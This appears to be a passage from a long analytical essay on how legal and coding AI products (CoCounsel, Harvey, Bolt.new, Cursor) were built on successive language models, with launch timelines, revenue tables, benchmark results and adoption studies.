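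Casetext had not yet said publicly which model CoCounsel used. On 14 March OpenAI announced GPT-4, and Casetext disclosed the same day that CoCounsel ran on it, as Fisher Phillips told its clients. Lawyers had therefore been able to buy a finished, tested GPT-4 product two weeks before OpenAI announced the model. CoCounsel cost around $200 a month, ten times as much as a ChatGPT subscription. Arredondo had worried about the price, but customers who compared it with a paralegal's salary found it cheap.

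Sale talks began about two months after launch. Thomson Reuters announced the purchase in June, for $650 million in cash, and completed it in August. The price was more than 30 times what Casetext had been earning annually before CoCounsel. Laura Safdie, the third co-founder, said the company could have raised more money and stayed independent, but the founders wanted Thomson Reuters' content and people.

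In the hypothetical example of the adoption lag, a company starting from nothing took 24 weeks to build its product, and a prepared company took one week. Casetext, as prepared as any legal company in 2022, took just under 24 weeks from the demonstration to the launch. Its ten years of work did not shorten development much, because the old product was a search engine and the new one was an assistant. That work did give it a working retrieval system, lawyers on staff who could tell good answers from bad ones, and thousands of existing clients. Casetext launched before GPT-4's public release only because OpenAI gave it access six months early. If OpenAI had released GPT-4 to everyone that September, Casetext's customers would still have waited until about March.

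Arredondo said in early 2024 that CoCounsel always lagged behind OpenAI's newest version, because a model that had improved in general might have got worse at what lawyers used it for. He said models that could take in much longer documents had "broken my heart" because they overlooked things in the middle of the text. He compared them to a boat with seats for 100 people that sinks if more than ten get on.

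### Harvey: a hundred questions from Reddit

Winston Weinberg, who had been a lawyer for one year, and Gabriel Pereyra, who had researched language models at Google and Meta, tested GPT-3 on landlord-tenant questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for free legal advice. They showed the model's answers to lawyers. Weinberg told OpenAI that the lawyers said they would have sent 86 out of 100 answers to a client without editing them.

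Casetext had looked at the same model, GPT-3, and dismissed it in ten minutes. Both judgments can be right because the tasks were different. In Harvey's test, lawyers judged whether short answers to tenants' common problems read well enough to send, and such answers need general knowledge and clear English. A research memo has to cite the decisions it relies on, and GPT-3 invented decisions. Harvey's result was good evidence that lawyers would find a use for language models, but poor evidence that the models were ready for the work of large firms, which Harvey pursued next.

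Harvey sought out famous firms to build trust. Weinberg reasoned that if a few of them relied on Harvey, smaller firms and the firms' own clients would follow. In November 2022 Harvey announced a $5 million investment led by OpenAI's startup fund. That month Allen & Overy, a London-based firm and one of the world's largest, began a trial. In February 2023 Allen & Overy announced that it was giving Harvey to more than 3,500 lawyers in 43 offices. The trial had taken about three months, close to the 12 weeks allowed for a customer's approval in the hypothetical example.

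The trial also produced one of the few early measurements of use. Lawyers had asked Harvey about 40,000 questions, and Pereyra told LawSites that almost a quarter of the firm used it daily and about 80 percent monthly. If a quarter of the 3,500 lawyers, or 875 people, had each asked just one question a day, they would have reached 40,000 in 46 working days, well short of the whole trial. So the daily figure probably describes its last weeks. Across the whole firm, 40,000 questions come to about 11 per lawyer in three months, which is a sign of wide curiosity but not yet of a change in how the firm worked.

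LawSites described Harvey as running on GPT-3 technology at that point, a month before OpenAI announced GPT-4.

Most other firms could not yet use Harvey. The company tuned a separate model for each client, first on general legal material and then on the firm's own documents, and kept each firm's model apart from the others. The founders compared this to putting an associate through law school and then teaching them how one firm works. The process was slow, and Pereyra said in 2023 that the company was trying not to grow too fast. Harvey had 40 customers at the start of 2024. In May, LawSites found that the product was still in early access and that few people outside the chosen customers had seen it. GPT-4 had been on sale for over a year by then, so the wait was mostly due to how Harvey had decided to use the model.

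### The custom model and the benchmark that overtook it

Harvey's most ambitious tuned model was for case law. Weinberg said retrieval alone could answer simple questions but was not much help to a lawyer looking for cases to support an argument. So Harvey and OpenAI further trained one of OpenAI's general models, first on the case law of Delaware and then on that of the whole United States, the equivalent of 10 billion tokens of text. They then showed lawyers at ten large firms answers from the new model and from GPT-4 side by side. The lawyers preferred the new model's answers 97 percent of the time, usually because they were longer and more complete.

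In August 2024 Harvey published BigLaw Bench, a test of tasks like those its customers did, with a scoring guide for each that rewards the points a good answer must contain and the sources it should give. Harvey's *Introducing BigLaw Bench* (2024) announced that its own models were well ahead of the public ones. Within a year the lead was gone, and in 2025 Harvey reported that seven models, three of them from developers other than OpenAI, outscored the system it had originally tested. Sacra, a research firm that estimates the finances of private companies, names Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3, xAI's Grok 3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 among the seven in *Harvey pivots to legal workflow OS*, and says Harvey scrapped its tuned model as a result.

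General models kept improving at legal reasoning without any special effort from Harvey. The custom model could not, because it was built on one particular general model, and moving to each new generation would have meant repeating the training. By Harvey's own figures, the leading general models rose from about 60 percent on the benchmark in 2024 (GPT-4o and its contemporaries) to about 90 percent with GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3.

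Harvey tested the seven models inside its own software, or scaffold, which it had adjusted to suit them. A new general model in Harvey's scaffold beat an older custom model that also ran in Harvey's scaffold, which suggests that the scaffold remained useful after the custom model had been surpassed. Harvey also wrote the benchmark, chose the tasks and sells the product, so the scores are better for comparing models with one another than for judging whether lawyers can rely on any of them.

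One benefit to customers of dropping the custom model was that Harvey could connect new models with far less effort, the company said, because it no longer had to teach each one basic legal reasoning. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Harvey had already tested it under early access and had its BigLaw Bench score of 89 percent ready within a day, according to Artificial Lawyer's *GPT-5 Tops Harvey’s BigLaw Bench Eval* (2025).

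### Workflows, and then a model again

By then Harvey had put its effort into what Weinberg calls process. Public documents include finished merger agreements but don't show the order in which a good lawyer does the work of producing one. Weinberg said in Sequoia's *How AI Breakout Harvey is Transforming Legal Services, with CEO Winston Weinberg* that many people had expected a model trained on every legal document to be able to practise law, which he compared to reading all the textbooks and then walking into a job. In May 2024 almost half of Harvey's 120 employees were lawyers, and most of them were writing down, step by step, how they had done particular tasks at their old firms.

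Engineers turned these steps into workflows, each of which passes a job through several models and searches. Harvey then combined the workflows back into one screen. When a lawyer uploads a share purchase agreement, Harvey offers to extract its warranties or summarise it, and the lawyer doesn't need to know that separate software does each. Other parts of the product search a firm's own files, fill a table with answers from as many as 10,000 documents, or let a firm and its client work in the same space. A better model improves all of these. When OpenAI released Deep Research, an agent that compiles reports from the web, Weinberg thought it could become one step in a hundred-step capital markets job.

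Chains of fixed steps made CoCounsel reliable in 2023, but Thomson Reuters has since been replacing them. The company's *From capability to confidence* describes a new version, built on an agent scaffold from Anthropic, in which the lawyer describes a result and the system plans the steps. Thomson Reuters showed it to lawyers in early 2026 and planned a general release later that year. The new version keeps the databases and citation checks, since an agent that plans its own research still needs real cases to read.

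In August 2026 Harvey went back to training a model. Tenet, which Harvey presented as a research preview, is built on Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights anyone can download. Harvey and its collaborators trained it on about 1,750 practice assignments, each with a short request from a fictional law partner and a file of documents, and a second model graded the work. Training took two months on about 150 chips and used no customer data. It taught Tenet to carry out long assignments, whereas the custom model of 2024 had learned the content of case law.

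Harvey tested Tenet on its Legal Agent Benchmark, which has more than 1,200 assignments in 24 areas of practice. Each assignment has about 50 points that the work must cover, and a model passes only if it covers all of them. Tenet passed almost twice as many assignments as plain Kimi K3, a gain of nine percentage points, so its pass rate is a little under one in five. One other model did better. The standard is harsh, since a model that covered each of 50 points 97 percent of the time would pass only 22 percent of assignments. It is reasonable for legal work, though, because a partner would have to find any point the model missed.

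It is hard to say whether Tenet will last longer than its predecessor. Moonshot or another company will release a better base model, and Harvey will have to train again. But Harvey can now do that in months with weights it already has, and Tenet's low cost of use is attractive even if it isn't the best model. Harvey also trained another downloadable model, GLM-5.2, to fill in document tables, and reported better answers than the strongest general models at about a tenth of the price.

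Training its own model also gives Harvey some protection against its suppliers. OpenAI is an investor in Harvey and sells it models. *AI-bolaget som tar över advokatjobben värderas till 140 miljarder* (Colliander, 2026), an article on the Swedish business site Realtid, points readers to another Realtid story about OpenAI's ambition to take over the daily work of law firms. Moonshot, whose model Tenet is based on, uses Harvey's results on its own website to recommend Kimi directly to legal teams. Thomson Reuters, which buys models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, has been developing its own for similar reasons. A law firm may still prefer a legal AI company to a model developer, because someone has to connect the firm's document system, keep clients' files separate and take responsibility for the citations.

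### Revenue and customers

Harvey's revenue has grown faster than that of almost any earlier legal software company. The table shows its annual recurring revenue as stated by Weinberg or the company and reported in Fortune (2025), in Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Reaches $100m ARR + 42% of AmLaw 100* (2025) and *Harvey Hits $190m ARR + Building ‘Memory’ Personalisation* (2026), and in Ambrogi's *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation* (2026), which took its figure from LinkedIn. The May 2026 revenue figure and the 2026 customer counts, except September's, are from Sacra.

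| Date | Annual recurring revenue | Customers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | $50 million | 235 |
| August 2025 | $100 million | over 500 |
| January 2026 | $190 million | over 1,000 |
| May 2026 | $300 million (estimate) | over 1,500 |
| September 2026 | $400 million | over 3,000 |

By September 2026 Harvey's customers included 80 percent of the 100 largest American law firms, up from 42 percent 13 months earlier. The number of customers had doubled since spring, while revenue rose by only a third. Revenue per customer fell from around $200,000 to about $133,000, so Harvey was probably signing up smaller firms and company legal departments, which it had kept out during its early-access years. The counts may not be strictly comparable. Investors valued the company at more than $15 billion, or about 39 times its revenue.

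Harvey's clearest rival among startups is the Swedish company Legora. Sacra's *$100M/year Harvey for the rest of the world* put Legora's revenue at about $100 million a year in the spring of 2026, with a valuation of $5.55 billion. Legora was not among the handful of companies that saw GPT-4 in 2022, so early access gave Harvey and Casetext a lead but did not stop another company from building a large business.

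### Licences, training and actual use

Revenue shows that firms are paying for the product, but not whether their lawyers use it. A firm may buy a licence for every lawyer because its clients ask about AI, or because it does not want to be the only firm without it.

The difference is clearest in CoCounsel's first year. Eleven months after launch, more than 45 large American firms, including six of the ten largest, had introduced it. Those firms employed over 50,000 lawyers. Ambrogi (2024) reported in *As Thomson Reuters Expands the Casetext CoCounsel AI Legal Assistant to Canada* that about 9,000 of them, or about 18 percent, had received hands-on training. Four people had done all the training, and at the same pace they would have needed more than four further years to train the rest. Thomson Reuters said it would expand the effort quickly, and many lawyers must have taught themselves. Still,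 most of the lawyers had yet to be shown how to use the product, even though it and the model were ready and the firms had signed. The hypothetical example allowed eight weeks for learning, which looks short for a profession like this one.

In February 2026 Thomson Reuters announced that CoCounsel had reached a million users in 107 countries and territories. The million includes tax, audit, compliance and trade staff as well as lawyers, because the company had by then put CoCounsel into many of its other products. *CoCounsel now available to one million professionals, says Thomson Reuters* (Legal IT Insider, 2026) more cautiously describes the million as people with access to CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters did not separate people who have CoCounsel in a program they already use from those who give it a deposition to prepare.

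The figures for Harvey come closer to measuring use. Sacra reports that more than 142,000 lawyers have it, and that in a year the number who use it in a given week quadrupled while monthly questions rose five and a half times. The average active lawyer was therefore asking nearly 40 percent more questions than a year before. These figures don't include how many of the 142,000 use it each week, so regular use could be normal or still a minority habit at most firms. Sacra also found that Harvey had spread faster in deal work than in litigation, where a wrong citation goes before a judge.

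There is less evidence about the quality of the work than about its quantity. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared several legal tools with human lawyers on seven kinds of task. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reported that Harvey came out ahead overall and that CoCounsel beat the lawyers on all four tasks Thomson Reuters entered. The companies chose which tasks to enter, and LexisNexis withdrew from all but one, so the results make the products look somewhat better than they are.

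The California Innocence Project, which does not bill by the hour, offers at least one example of CoCounsel's effect on real cases. It reviews applications from prisoners who say they did not commit the crime. Each application comes with thousands of pages of police reports and transcripts, and the project estimated that its backlog was four years long. It began using CoCounsel to find details such as a witness who had first identified somebody else. Casetext's founder, Heller, said that by late 2023, after months of use, the project believed it had cut the backlog in half. The estimate is second-hand, but the project had no reason to buy a licence for appearances.

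## Bolt.new: a shelved prototype revived by Claude 3.5 Sonnet

In February 2024, the software company StackBlitz had a prototype that turned a written request into a working web application, but the models of the time wrote poor code and the company shelved it. In June it tried Anthropic's new model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and went back to the idea. It launched the result, Bolt.new, on 3 October 2024. The idea and most of the underlying technology had not changed since February, so this case comes closer than Casetext's or Harvey's to showing what a better model alone can do for a product.

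### A programming environment inside a browser tab

Eric Simons and Albert Pai founded StackBlitz in 2017. Their previous company taught people to code online, and many beginners gave up before writing a line because they could not set up their computers, according to Contrary Research, which publishes studies of private companies. Web developers usually need Node.js (a program that runs JavaScript outside the browser), the right versions of shared code packages, and a server that displays the site as they work on it. StackBlitz aimed to provide all of this on a web page.

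The technology, WebContainers, took more than four years to build. Simons explained it in Latent Space's *Bolt.new, Flow Engineering for Code Agents, and >$8m ARR in 2 months*, a podcast interview. It works roughly like this:

1. The browser downloads a tiny operating system, about a megabyte in size, which StackBlitz wrote in WebAssembly, a low-level code format that browsers can run quickly.
2. The operating system starts in about a tenth of a second and runs Node.js inside the tab.
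3. Node.js installs the packages the project needs and starts the project's own web server, also inside the tab.
4. A service worker, a browser feature meant to let websites work offline, catches requests for the project's address and passes them to that server.
5. The project appears in a preview window as an ordinary website, though the user's own computer is doing all the work.

Professional programmers admired this but already had working computers. By 2022, two million people a month used StackBlitz, most for free. Large companies had seemed keen on a paid version in 2021, so StackBlitz spent a year building one, but they were no longer interested when it was ready in 2023. Simons called this "false demand" in *We had 90 days to ship or shut down* (Get Paid with Manny Medina, 2025). Like Kite, StackBlitz had many users and very little income.

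Sources disagree on how little annual recurring revenue StackBlitz had before it launched Bolt.new. The transcript of a conference talk by Simons, *Bolt.new* (2025), gives $7.7 million. Founderboat's *Bolt.new / Stackblitz* (2025) summarises a podcast interview in which Simons said it was $600,000 to $700,000, and that it grew from $0.7 million to $20.7 million in about two months. The lower figure is almost certainly right. Simons also said in the conference talk that the company had been getting ready to close and that another $100,000 would have been "game-changing", which makes no sense for a company of fewer than 20 people earning $7.7 million. The transcriber probably misheard "0.7".

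WebContainers turned out to suit people who could not program, because they have the most trouble setting up a computer for programming. An AI app builder has to run the code its model writes. If it rented a cloud computer for each user, it would pay even for visitors who never buy anything. With WebContainers, running a visitor's app costs StackBlitz almost nothing, although it still pays Anthropic for the model.

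WebContainers also helped Bolt find errors. Because StackBlitz had written the whole operating system, its engineers could add monitoring at every level. When an app failed, Bolt listed the errors beside a "fix it" button, which sent them and the state of the project to the model to attempt a repair. AutoGPT had no such outside check on its mistakes. A tool that runs on the user's computer can also collect error messages, but it has more trouble telling whether a fault is in the code or in the computer's settings.

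### February and October 2024

Simons said the first attempt failed because the models wrote code too slowly and not accurately enough. The team could have improved the code with a lot of retrieval, the technique Casetext used to feed court decisions to GPT-4, but that caused other problems. Simons called the models state of the art but did not name them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet could write a small application directly from the request. Simons called it "the enabling technology that made this product possible, period" in *bolt.new from StackBlitz*, an article by Evil Martians, an engineering firm that works for StackBlitz. The model made the retrieval software, a compensating part, unnecessary. It also produced code worth running in WebContainers, an amplifying part.

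The comparison has weaknesses. Simons judged the two versions by eye and published no success rates, and Anthropic is an important supplier to StackBlitz. The October product also had a new interface, built from scratch with little more than a text box, because StackBlitz's existing screens were for programmers. But a better interface would not have fixed the February prototype, because it failed at writing code, which only the model did.

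| Date in 2024 | Event | Days since the model's release |
|---|---|---|
| February | StackBlitz builds a prototype and shelves it | |
| 20 June | Anthropic releases Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0 |
| 1 July | StackBlitz commits to building Bolt | 11 |
| 3 October | StackBlitz launches Bolt | 105 |

StackBlitz's early access to the model made little difference. It gave the company a lead of a few weeks at most, and StackBlitz committed to Bolt only after the public release, when any rival could have started too. By contrast, OpenAI had given Casetext a six-month lead.

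Deciding took the first 11 days. Simons then laid off seven or eight people and told the remaining 15 or so that they had 90 days, until the next board meeting, to get Bolt online. If it failed, they would start to wind the company down. Poyar writes in *How Bolt.new hit $40M ARR in 5 months* that StackBlitz was weeks from closing, but according to Get Paid with Manny Medina, it had 18 months of money. Both may be true, since a company can decide to close before its cash runs out.

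Over the next 94 days the team built the new interface, an agent that broke a request into smaller tasks, and the error monitoring. It also connected Bolt to Netlify, a web hosting company, so that users could put a finished site online without opening an account. The team put little thought into pricing and kept the old product's $9 monthly plan. A former marketing executive told Asplund, in *Marketing executive at Bolt.new on AI code editor adoption patterns*, that StackBlitz hoped big companies would see Bolt and pay to run WebContainers on their own machines, and had not meant Bolt to earn much by itself.

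The 105 days are 15 weeks, which is closer to the unprepared company's 24 weeks in the hypothetical example than to the prepared company's one week, despite StackBlitz's seven years of work. StackBlitz lost almost nothing by shelving the prototype in February, but in July the team still had to build nearly everything except WebContainers. It could have written much of the interface and monitoring in the spring, while waiting for a better model. But Bolt was one of about five ideas the company tried that year, and nobody there knew it was the one to keep ready.

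The team could not have learned this from test users either. Simons said people who tried Bolt before the launch gave the same enthusiastic feedback that early users had given StackBlitz.

### From $60,000 to $40 million in five months

StackBlitz announced Bolt in a single Twitter post with a 43-second video, and at ViteConf, its online conference for web developers. Bolt started with an audience, since 30,000 to 50,000 people signed up for the conference each year and more than two million a month were using the company's older product.

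| Time since launch | Annual recurring revenue |
|---|---|
| 1 day | $60,000 |
| 1 week | $1 million |
| 4 weeks | $4 million |
| 2 months | $20 million |
| 5 months | $40 million |

At $9 a month, the first day's figure equals only about 550 subscriptions. Poyar says it took three months to reach the $20 million, but Simons said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Software Supernova* that it took eight weeks, and most accounts agree with him.

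Once online, Bolt avoided most of the usual delay in adoption. Visitors needed no credit card and at first did not have to log in. Individuals didn't need a security department's approval, and they could see within minutes what the product did. Simons's mother, who is about 70, used it to make a site about her years as a nurse. StackBlitz could afford to offer such open access partly because the apps ran on visitors' own computers.

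A company could grow this fast without WebContainers, though. Lovable, a rival founded in 2023, reported $40 million in annual recurring revenue about five months after launch, without StackBlitz's seven years of preparation. Contrary Research found the two companies' growth comparable. StackBlitz's preparation probably reduced its costs more than it sped up its growth.

Contrary Research reported that Bolt's users temporarily exhausted Anthropic's computing capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no customer had grown faster. A product that is ready when a suitable model arrives can therefore bring in users faster than the model's developer can serve them. At StackBlitz, Simons and his chief of staff answered every support request from the first 30,000 subscribers. Simons feared that users would lose faith in the brittle product, so he began weekly video sessions to show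 them what the team was fixing.

The $9 plan lasted days. Some people used up a month's allowance of tokens on the first day, and Simons spent a weekend designing plans that went up to $200 a month. Simons estimated that Bolt had 30,000 to 40,000 paying customers in its second month. With revenue running at $20 million a year, they were paying an average of $42 to $56 a month, so a good number were building more than one small website. One freelancer reportedly spent $7 on Bolt to make a web app and charged the client $9,000.

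### The users who did not stay

Annual recurring revenue is one month's subscription revenue multiplied by 12, which assumes that every subscriber stays for a year. If Bolt had $20 million in annual recurring revenue and a tenth of its subscribers left each month, its existing subscribers would bring in about $12 million over the following year. If a fifth left each month, they would bring in less than $8 million. New subscribers can hide these losses for as long as they keep coming.

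Bolt's revenue growth had already slowed by the spring. It added $16 million in the second month, then $20 million over the next three, or under $7 million a month. Registrations did not slow in the same way. Bolt had three million registered users in March 2025, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Inside Bolt*, and by the summer it claimed five million and was adding more than a million a month. A smaller share of the people trying it seem to have become lasting customers.

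The former marketing executive saw many people test Bolt once and never return. Some hit the early token limits just as they were making progress. Others understood what Bolt could do but had nothing they wanted to build. The executive also disputed that Bolt worked for people with no technical knowledge, because anyone who wanted to finish an app properly would end up editing code. Simons said that 60 to 70 percent of users were not developers, so this problem affected most users.

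In Asplund's early 2026 interview for the research firm Sacra, *Eric Simons, CEO of Bolt, on consumer vs. B2B vibe coding*, Simons said StackBlitz had spent the first half of 2025 working out whether Bolt should become a mass-market website builder. It decided against this mainly because ordinary users left quickly and could easily switch to a rival. Product and engineering teams inside companies stayed, as business software customers usually do, and StackBlitz concentrated on them from the third quarter of 2025.

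### Selling to product managers

Product managers decide what software should do, and they usually write a request and wait for an engineer. Bolt let them make prototypes themselves. At first the prototypes looked generic because Bolt did not have a company's own buttons, typefaces and layouts, and engineers had to rewrite everything before release. Simons gave the example of Mastercard, whose managers would not want a prototype that looked like Visa.

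StackBlitz spent six to nine months on this problem, first setting up each large customer by hand, then automating the work. Its design agent now reads a company's code and design files for an average of 53 minutes and builds a library from them. The company's staff can then make a prototype in its style in about five minutes. Anthropic's customer story on StackBlitz reports that more than 10,000 users have uploaded a design system. The agent uses Claude Opus 4.7, which gave StackBlitz the best results in the long research phase.

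This work depended on each customer's own material, and a better model did not remove the need for it. But when the agent StackBlitz had written for the 2024 launch needed a major overhaul, the company replaced it with the Claude Agent SDK, a kit based on the scaffold of Anthropic's own coding agent. A founding engineer said StackBlitz had only a couple of people working on the agent and could not match Anthropic's team. StackBlitz kept WebContainers. Simons said in early 2026 that the company was profitable, with a gross margin (the share of revenue left after paying to provide the service) of nearly 70 percent, and gave WebContainers much of the credit.

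Getting newer models to Bolt's users now takes far less work than the first one did. Claude Opus 4.6 was running in Bolt by February 2026, and according to Bolt.new's home page, *Bolt AI builder*, the software chooses a model for each task. Using Bolt still takes some effort, though. In *Bolt no-code review*, Cawley (2026) judged in July that a single prompt could "eventually" produce a web app.

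Business customers are also slower to win than the crowd of October 2024. Simons told Asplund that companies want a pilot first and that many are confused about how to begin. To make approval easier, StackBlitz lets customers run Bolt's apps on Microsoft's Azure cloud, under security tools their staff may already use. According to a Bolt advertisement for Opus 4.6, 72 percent of product teams in the Fortune 500 use Bolt. Yet business customers supplied only about a quarter of StackBlitz's revenue in early 2026, some 20 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. Many of those product teams probably have a few people on personal subscriptions, or a trial that nobody has extended.

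Simons expected the business share to exceed half during 2026, but he did not treat a signed contract as proof of use. StackBlitz had watched companies buy almost any software in 2021 and, a year later, cancel whatever they were not using, and he thought the same could happen with AI.

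## Cursor: an editor with users in place when better models came

When Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, StackBlitz had a shelved prototype and needed 105 days to turn it into Bolt.new. Anysphere, a small San Francisco company, already sold a code editor called Cursor, whose customers could switch to a new model by picking it from a menu. Anysphere is closer to the prepared company in the hypothetical example than Casetext or StackBlitz is, because it had a finished product and paying users when stronger models arrived, though it bought those models from companies that would soon compete with it.

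### A bet on scaling laws

Michael Truell, Sualeh Asif, Arvid Lunnemark and Aman Sanger met as students at MIT and founded Anysphere in 2022. Gupta (2025), in *How Cursor Grows*, traces their thinking to the scaling laws that OpenAI's researchers published in 2020. The researchers had trained language models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text fell smoothly as they added data and computing power, by about a tenth for each tenfold increase in computing power. In 2021 the four students tried an early version of GitHub Copilot, the first AI product they found useful.

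Cursor's founders concluded that all programming would eventually pass through AI models. Programmers would then spend their time describing what they wanted and checking the result. The editor would have to change a great deal to suit that work, so the founders wanted to own it. The scaling laws support only part of this reasoning, because they don't predict how good a model will be at a particular job or which company will sell the software that uses it.

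The founders first spent four months on software that predicted a mechanical engineer's next change to a 3D design. They avoided coding tools because Microsoft and dozens of other companies were already in that market. But none of the founders was a mechanical engineer, the internet holds far less design data than code, and AI for 3D shapes was well behind AI for text. A company that waits for better models also has to pick a field in which model developers are making progress. The founders' second choice, coding, was much better in that respect, because model developers had plenty of code to train on and a strong interest in doing so.

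The founders told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that they had early access to GPT-4 from the end of 2022. They launched the editor in March 2023, within three months of writing the first line of code, according to Gupta. If he is right, they started it at about the time they got access to the model. OpenAI had shown GPT-4 to Casetext a few months earlier. OpenAI's startup fund also invested in Anysphere.

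Anysphere built Cursor by copying and modifying the published code of VS Code, Microsoft's free editor, which about three quarters of developers used in 2024. Programmers call such a copy a fork. A plug-in for VS Code would have been quicker to build, but it could have changed only the parts of the editor that Microsoft opens to outsiders. Contrary Research reports that Cursor offers to import a user's VS Code settings and extensions when it first starts. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a study by the research group METR, notes that this makes it easy for VS Code users to switch. Because Cursor is a fork, Anysphere has to keep merging Microsoft's updates into its own version.

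### What was ready for a stronger model

Kite's founder had complained that the models of his day took too little account of code outside the immediate passage. Cursor deals with this by searching the project for relevant code before it calls the model, much as Casetext searched for court decisions. According to Contrary Research, the search works roughly like this:

1. Cursor computes a short fingerprint of every file, and a fingerprint of every folder from the fingerprints of its contents.
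2. When the code changes, it compares the new fingerprints with the old ones and uploads only the files that differ. If every folder holds ten items, a project of 10,000 files has four levels, and Cursor can find one changed file after about 40 comparisons.
3. It cuts the files into pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers, so that pieces of code with similar meanings get similar numbers.
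4. When the programmer makes a request, Cursor converts the request in the same way, finds the pieces closest to it and sends them to the model.

For a second component, Apply, Anysphere trained its own small model. The large model suggests a change, and Apply makes it in the right places in the programmer's files. The programmer then sees the old and new versions side by side and accepts or rejects each edit. Anysphere trained another small model to predict the programmer's next edit, which it must do quickly to be useful. By January 2025 this model was producing more than a billion characters of edits a day.

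Anysphere released agent mode later, in November 2024, and made it the default in February 2025. The agent searches the project, edits several files, runs commands and reads the errors, in much the same loop as AutoGPT. It saves a copy of the project before each change so the user can go back. The agent is an amplifying part because a better model makes it more valuable. Apply is probably at least partly a compensating part, because a model that edits files accurately on its own needs less help.

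### The model menu

Anysphere could sell access to every developer's models, so it did not have to guess which developer would have the best one. In September 2025, Cursor's menu listed 33 models, among them OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. When a developer releases a new model, Anysphere connects it to the same search, editing tools and agent, and adds it to the menu. Programmers can use the new model without installing anything or signing a contract with a new supplier, and an employer that has approved Cursor may not need to approve it again.

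In the hypothetical example, the prepared company took a week to connect the new model and no time to approve it. Both figures are believable for an editor whose users pick a model from a menu, though Claude Fable 5 was a harder test of the first figure in June 2026. The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that people will choose the new model once it is on the menu.

Price is one reason Cursor's users may not switch to a stronger model when it comes out. Cursor ranks models on CursorBench, its own set of coding tasks. In November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Neon ranked first, scoring 63.7 percent at an average cost of $6.54 a task. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 56.5 percent at $10.51, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 37.5 percent at 31 cents. Someone fixing a typo has little reason to pay for Neon. Cursor can also choose the model automatically, and it tends to send simple jobs to fast models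 and harder ones to larger models. A stronger model may therefore be available to every user on the first day and still handle only a small share of the tasks.

### Revenue and model releases

If Cursor needed only a better model, its revenue should have jumped after each major model release. This is hard to test because published accounts often give the wrong date for a correct revenue figure.

Gupta wrote in July 2025 that Cursor reached $100 million in annual recurring revenue "in just 12 months" after launch, which would put the milestone in March 2024. Asplund's *Cursor at $100M ARR* estimates only about $19 million for June 2024 and puts the $100 million at the end of that year. The 12 months must therefore run from late 2023, when annual recurring revenue was $1 million, according to the estimate in Asplund's *Cursor at $65M ARR*. Contrary Research gives Cursor's growth as 9,900 percent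 a year as of December 2025. That rate matches the growth from $1 million to $100 million during 2024, and would have taken revenue to $10 billion by the end of 2025. Sacra's *Why SpaceX bought Cursor* puts revenue at $4 billion "in 2025", up from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025, so the $4 billion must belong to 2026.

The table leaves out the $4 billion figure because its month is unclear. Both 2026 figures come from The Decoder. The growth rates are averages, and they are rough because the dates are only accurate to the month.

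| Date | Annualised revenue | Average monthly growth since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | $1 million | | Asplund |
| June 2024 | $19 million | 52% | Asplund |
| End of 2024 | $100 million | 32% | Asplund |
| Start of July 2025 | over $500 million | 31% | Gupta |
| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | 16% | Sacra |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | 29% | The Decoder |
| End of April 2026 | $3 billion | 22% | The Decoder |

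Cursor and GPT-4 both came out in March 2023, but a strong new model and an editor built for it were not enough to bring in much revenue quickly. Eight months later, Cursor's revenue was still only about $1 million. Its revenue then grew fastest in percentage terms before Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, though fast percentage growth is easier from a small base. In dollars, annualised revenue rose by less than $3 million a month before that release and by more than $13 million a month in the half-year after it. These figures neither prove nor rule out a large effect from Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

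Cursor's revenue growth held at about 31 percent a month in the first half of 2025, when a company of that size would normally slow down. Cursor made its agent the default in February, the same month Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the agent and a model that could work through many steps depended on each other, the revenue figures cannot show how much each contributed to the growth.

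The clearest sign that a model release sped up Cursor's growth came at the end of 2025. Growth had fallen to 16 percent a month, and the rate nearly doubled after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes that month as a turning point for AI programming. Cursor's own new features in December, including a visual editor for web pages, were small by comparison.

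But by then the revenue figures also reflected how much each customer used the product. In mid-2025 Cursor stopped selling a fixed number of requests and began charging by use, according to Simplify, a jobs site. The $20 plan now covered about 225 requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Some customers ran out after a few prompts, and Truell apologised and offered refunds. A model that led people to give the agent longer jobs could therefore raise revenue without adding customers.

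At the end of 2024, about 360,000 people, most of them individual developers, were paying an average of $276 a year for Cursor. Kite's founder, by contrast, had concluded that individual programmers do not pay for tools. Like Bolt's early subscribers, Cursor's individual customers did not have to wait for an employer's approval. Companies followed, and half of the Fortune 500 were customers by June 2025.

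### Studies of what programmers produced

Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago, used the release of Cursor's agent to measure whether programmers got more done with the editor. The data covered about 1,000 organisations and 86,665 developers, but the main result compares 24 organisations that already used Cursor with 8 that did not, before and after the agent became the default. The newsletter article *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents?*, from Research-Driven Engineering Leadership, summarises the study.

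This design is called difference-in-differences. Suppose merged code changes rose by 50 percent at the organisations with Cursor and by 8 percent at the others. The 8 percent is attributed to things that affected everyone, such as a busier season. Dividing 1.50 by 1.08 leaves a rise of about 39 percent, which is the estimated effect of the agent. Sarkar's actual estimate was also 39 percent more merged changes a week. Organisations did not undo merged changes significantly more often in the following six months, so the extra code was not obviously bad.

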